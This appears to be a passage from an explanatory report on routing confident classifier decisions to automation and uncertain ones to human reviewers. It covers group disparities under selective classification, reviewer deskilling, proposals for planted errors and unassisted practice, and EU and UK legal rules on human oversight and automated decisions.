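Confident errors may fall mostly on one group of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays or text. In each, models tend to learn a shortcut that works for most cases and fails for some. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

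Jones and colleagues applied one confidence threshold to everyone and raised it step by step. Average accuracy on the cases the model still answered rose in all five datasets. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were much worse:

- on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy fell as the threshold rose
- on the X-rays and two other datasets, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others
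- on pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% at 50% coverage, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

To explain this, they give each prediction a margin. Its size is the model's confidence, on a scale that starts at zero when the model is completely unsure, and its sign is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold of τ removes every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ, which leaves

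accuracy = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

Suppose the margins for one group follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on 84% of this group without a threshold, and on 96% of the predictions that remain with τ = 1. For a second group with the same spread but a mean of −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, because the threshold removes a larger share of the right predictions than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, a higher threshold raises accuracy if the model's accuracy without a threshold is at least 50%, and lowers it otherwise.

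A group's accuracy can also fall when it starts above 50%, if the model is unusually confident in its errors. In this invented example, group B makes up 100 of the 1,000 cases.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Model's accuracy on all cases | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Automatic decisions | 720 | 55 | 775 |
| Errors among automatic decisions | 20 | 25 | 45 |
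| Accuracy of automatic decisions | 97% | 55% | 94% |

A quarter of the people in group B get a wrong decision that no reviewer sees, compared with about 2% of group A. A manager who looked only at the last column would miss this difference and see accuracy rise from 87% to 94%.

The final outcome also depends on the reviewers, whom Jones and colleagues did not study. If reviewers are right on 75% of the routed cases in both groups, about 64 people in group B get a right answer, slightly more than the 60 the model would have got right alone. Sending all of group B to reviewers would raise that to 75, but the organisation would need to know who belongs to the group, and many systems do not record this.

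A better solution is to make the model's accuracy more equal across groups. Jones and colleagues retrained their models to minimise the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. Accuracy became much more similar across groups, and raising the confidence threshold then helped the worst-performing group too. However, this method needs group labels in the training data.

Being sent to a reviewer can itself be a disadvantage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so a confidence threshold withholds more predictions about them. If review takes a week and an automatic answer takes a second, people in those groups wait longer on average for a loan or a benefit. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could deliberately use the model's uncertainty as an excuse to delay people it would rather not serve.

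Abstention can also make decisions fairer, because a classifier that must decide every case cannot always satisfy certain definitions of fairness. But according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), methods for balancing abstention usually check only broad groups and can miss differences between smaller groups within them. An organisation that compares men with women could overlook a problem that affects only older women. It should therefore break down its audit results and referral rates by group, though a small group may need a larger sample than a random audit provides.

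### Bainbridge and the loss of practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers leave people the tasks they cannot automate, along with the tiring work of watching the machine. Operators who no longer do the routine work lose the practice they need for the rare moments when they have to take over, so they need more training than before. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes her worry that automated systems are "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

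Reviewers in the worked example still decide 1,000 cases, so they get far more practice than the people Bainbridge had in mind, who watch industrial plants that rarely fail. But every case the reviewers see is difficult, and they may never learn whether they were right. The bigger problem may be for new staff, who would once have learned the work on the 9,000 easier cases.

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors at several centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards.

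There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains the whole drop. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. It also did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though they probably would have if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial found that this kind of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less clear why doctors would come to depend on it. According to the review, research on earlier technologies is also mostly evidence against skill loss. Finally, the doctors in this study had worked with AI beside them, whereas routing takes the easy cases away from reviewers, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who don't see the model's answers.

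Other research suggests that the effect depends on how people use AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites evidence from medical training and software that some people lose a skill, while others never acquire it or learn it wrongly. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people left less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they received feedback on how they were using it. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who works through each case should keep more skill than one who simply approves predictions.

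### Proposals for keeping reviewers able to check

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies of over-reliance, software developers' accounts of losing track of the code they review, and early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this evidence about oversight is indirect, since writing an essay is very different from catching someone else's error.

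They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks the user to authorise a plan in progress. This reply is weaker for classifiers, because a reviewer usually has one prediction to judge and time to judge it.

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures that are inexpensive enough to try even if the claim is exaggerated. Staff would regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Supervisors would plant known errors and give reviewers who missed them a break, a different task or more training. Reviewers would not benefit personally from approving output, and managers would drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues compiled these measures from earlier research and did not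 test them together.

Unassisted practice adds errors when the model is more accurate than the staff. If reviewers decided 300 of the confident cases and were right on 95% instead of the model's 98%, the organisation would make nine extra errors. It can avoid this by combining practice with the random audit. Staff decide the 300 sampled cases without seeing the model's answers, and the model's decision stands unless an expert confirms that it was wrong. The practice then doesn't reduce accuracy, and new staff get feedback on some ordinary cases.

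### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Developers must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

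Awareness alone may achieve little, since training did not stop the physicians in Pakistan from using faulty advice. Article 14 also does not require a person to decide every case. A company could comply while letting software decide the high-confidence cases, as long as people can monitor the software and intervene.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The bank in the running example may never have to comply, because Annex III excludes software for detecting financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring.

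Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

The legal risk in routing therefore lies mainly in the automatic stream, because no person takes part in those 9,000 confident decisions. If these decisions have significant effects, Article 22 restricts them however accurate they are.

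The Dutch data protection authority recently fined Uber about €825 million because its software automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The case covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

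### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of the rule. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that new Articles 22A to 22D replaced the UK's Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new articles generally allow automated decisions with safeguards, such as letting people contest the outcome and have a person intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

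The new text counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, explains how it would apply this in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
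- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

This has to happen before every decision takes effect, and the organisation should record the person's part in it. The ICO says that occasional spot-checks are not enough, because some decisions would never be checked. A random audit can therefore show how accurate the automatic stream is, but those decisions still count as automated in law. The guidance is still a draft, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, lists its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

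Clicking a button does not by itself count as human involvement in a decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, describes a tool that rates job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager studies the green applicants but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated decisions. By that reasoning, if reviewers in the worked example copy the model's answer on 400 of their 1,000 cases, the organisation has 9,400 solely automated decisions instead of 9,000.

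### Green's criticism and the reply

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules calling for human oversight of algorithms can do harm. He compared 41 such policies for government algorithms with research on how people use these tools. He concluded that people often cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, the blame can fall on that person instead of on those who chose or built the system.

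The experiments on over-reliance support the factual part of this argument. Mitchell and colleagues likewise observe that oversight rules list what people must be able to do but rarely address whether people can realistically do it.

One argument for oversight rules is that they also settle who is responsible. A person harmed by a decision can turn to someone with the authority to change it, and a regulator can penalise an organisation that provides no such person, as the Dutch regulator did with Uber. The ICO says an organisation cannot pass its responsibility on to an AI system. Without these rules, a company could more easily treat a wrong decision as a software fault for which nobody is responsible.

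This is a good reason to have a rule, but it does not show that review prevents errors. The Uber case concerned a lack of review and gives no evidence of how many wrong deactivations a reviewer would have caught. It is also unfair to hold reviewers responsible if they lack the time or information to disagree with the model. The UK's criteria partly address this by requiring that reviewers have authority and training.

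Green's proposal would go further by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to present evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the case. The proposal is compatible with naming a responsible person, and planted errors and blind audits could supply much of the evidence. None of Article 14, Article 22 and the UK's draft test sets a minimum share of the model's errors that reviewers must catch.
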